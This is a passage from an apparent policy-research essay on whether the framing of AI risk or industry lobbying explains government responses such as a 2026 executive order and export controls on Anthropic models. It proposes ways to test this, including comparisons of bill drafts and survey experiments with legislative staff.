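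Incidents can determine when governments act. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said officials were considering an order under which such models would be "proven safe" before release. The order Trump signed in June made review before release voluntary, so Mythos seems to explain the order's timing better than its content.

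### Isolating the effect of framing

Framing is hard to separate from these explanations because it may result from them. A government with no frontier developers may describe AI as a question of access because doing so suits its interests. In that case, changing the description would do little to change its policy.

Researchers could compare successive drafts of a bill with lobbying records and the dates of elections and incidents to help determine whether framing or lobbying shaped it. Framing would be a more likely cause if sponsors first redefined the harm and then changed the duties to match. If the duties shrank after meetings with companies while the definition stayed the same, lobbying would be the better explanation. American states are a good place to look because they have similar legal systems and deal with the same developers.

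On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. One would expect this from officials who saw the models mainly as a security threat, since the controls kept foreigners from using the models without making the models safer for Americans. But the government may also have chosen export controls because it already had the power to use them. Comparing other governments' responses to the same models would be more informative if researchers could find governments with similar powers but different views of the danger.

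Researchers could rule out more of the alternative explanations by adapting Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments for legislators' staff. All participants would receive the same test results for a model, described to some as a security threat, to others as a product defect and to the rest as a rights issue. They would then choose a lead agency and decide what the developer must do. With enough participants, random assignment would make the groups similar in party, home state and exposure to lobbyists, so a clear difference in their choices would probably come from the framing. The experiment would still measure only survey answers, which carry much less political risk for a legislator's office than a vote against a large employer.
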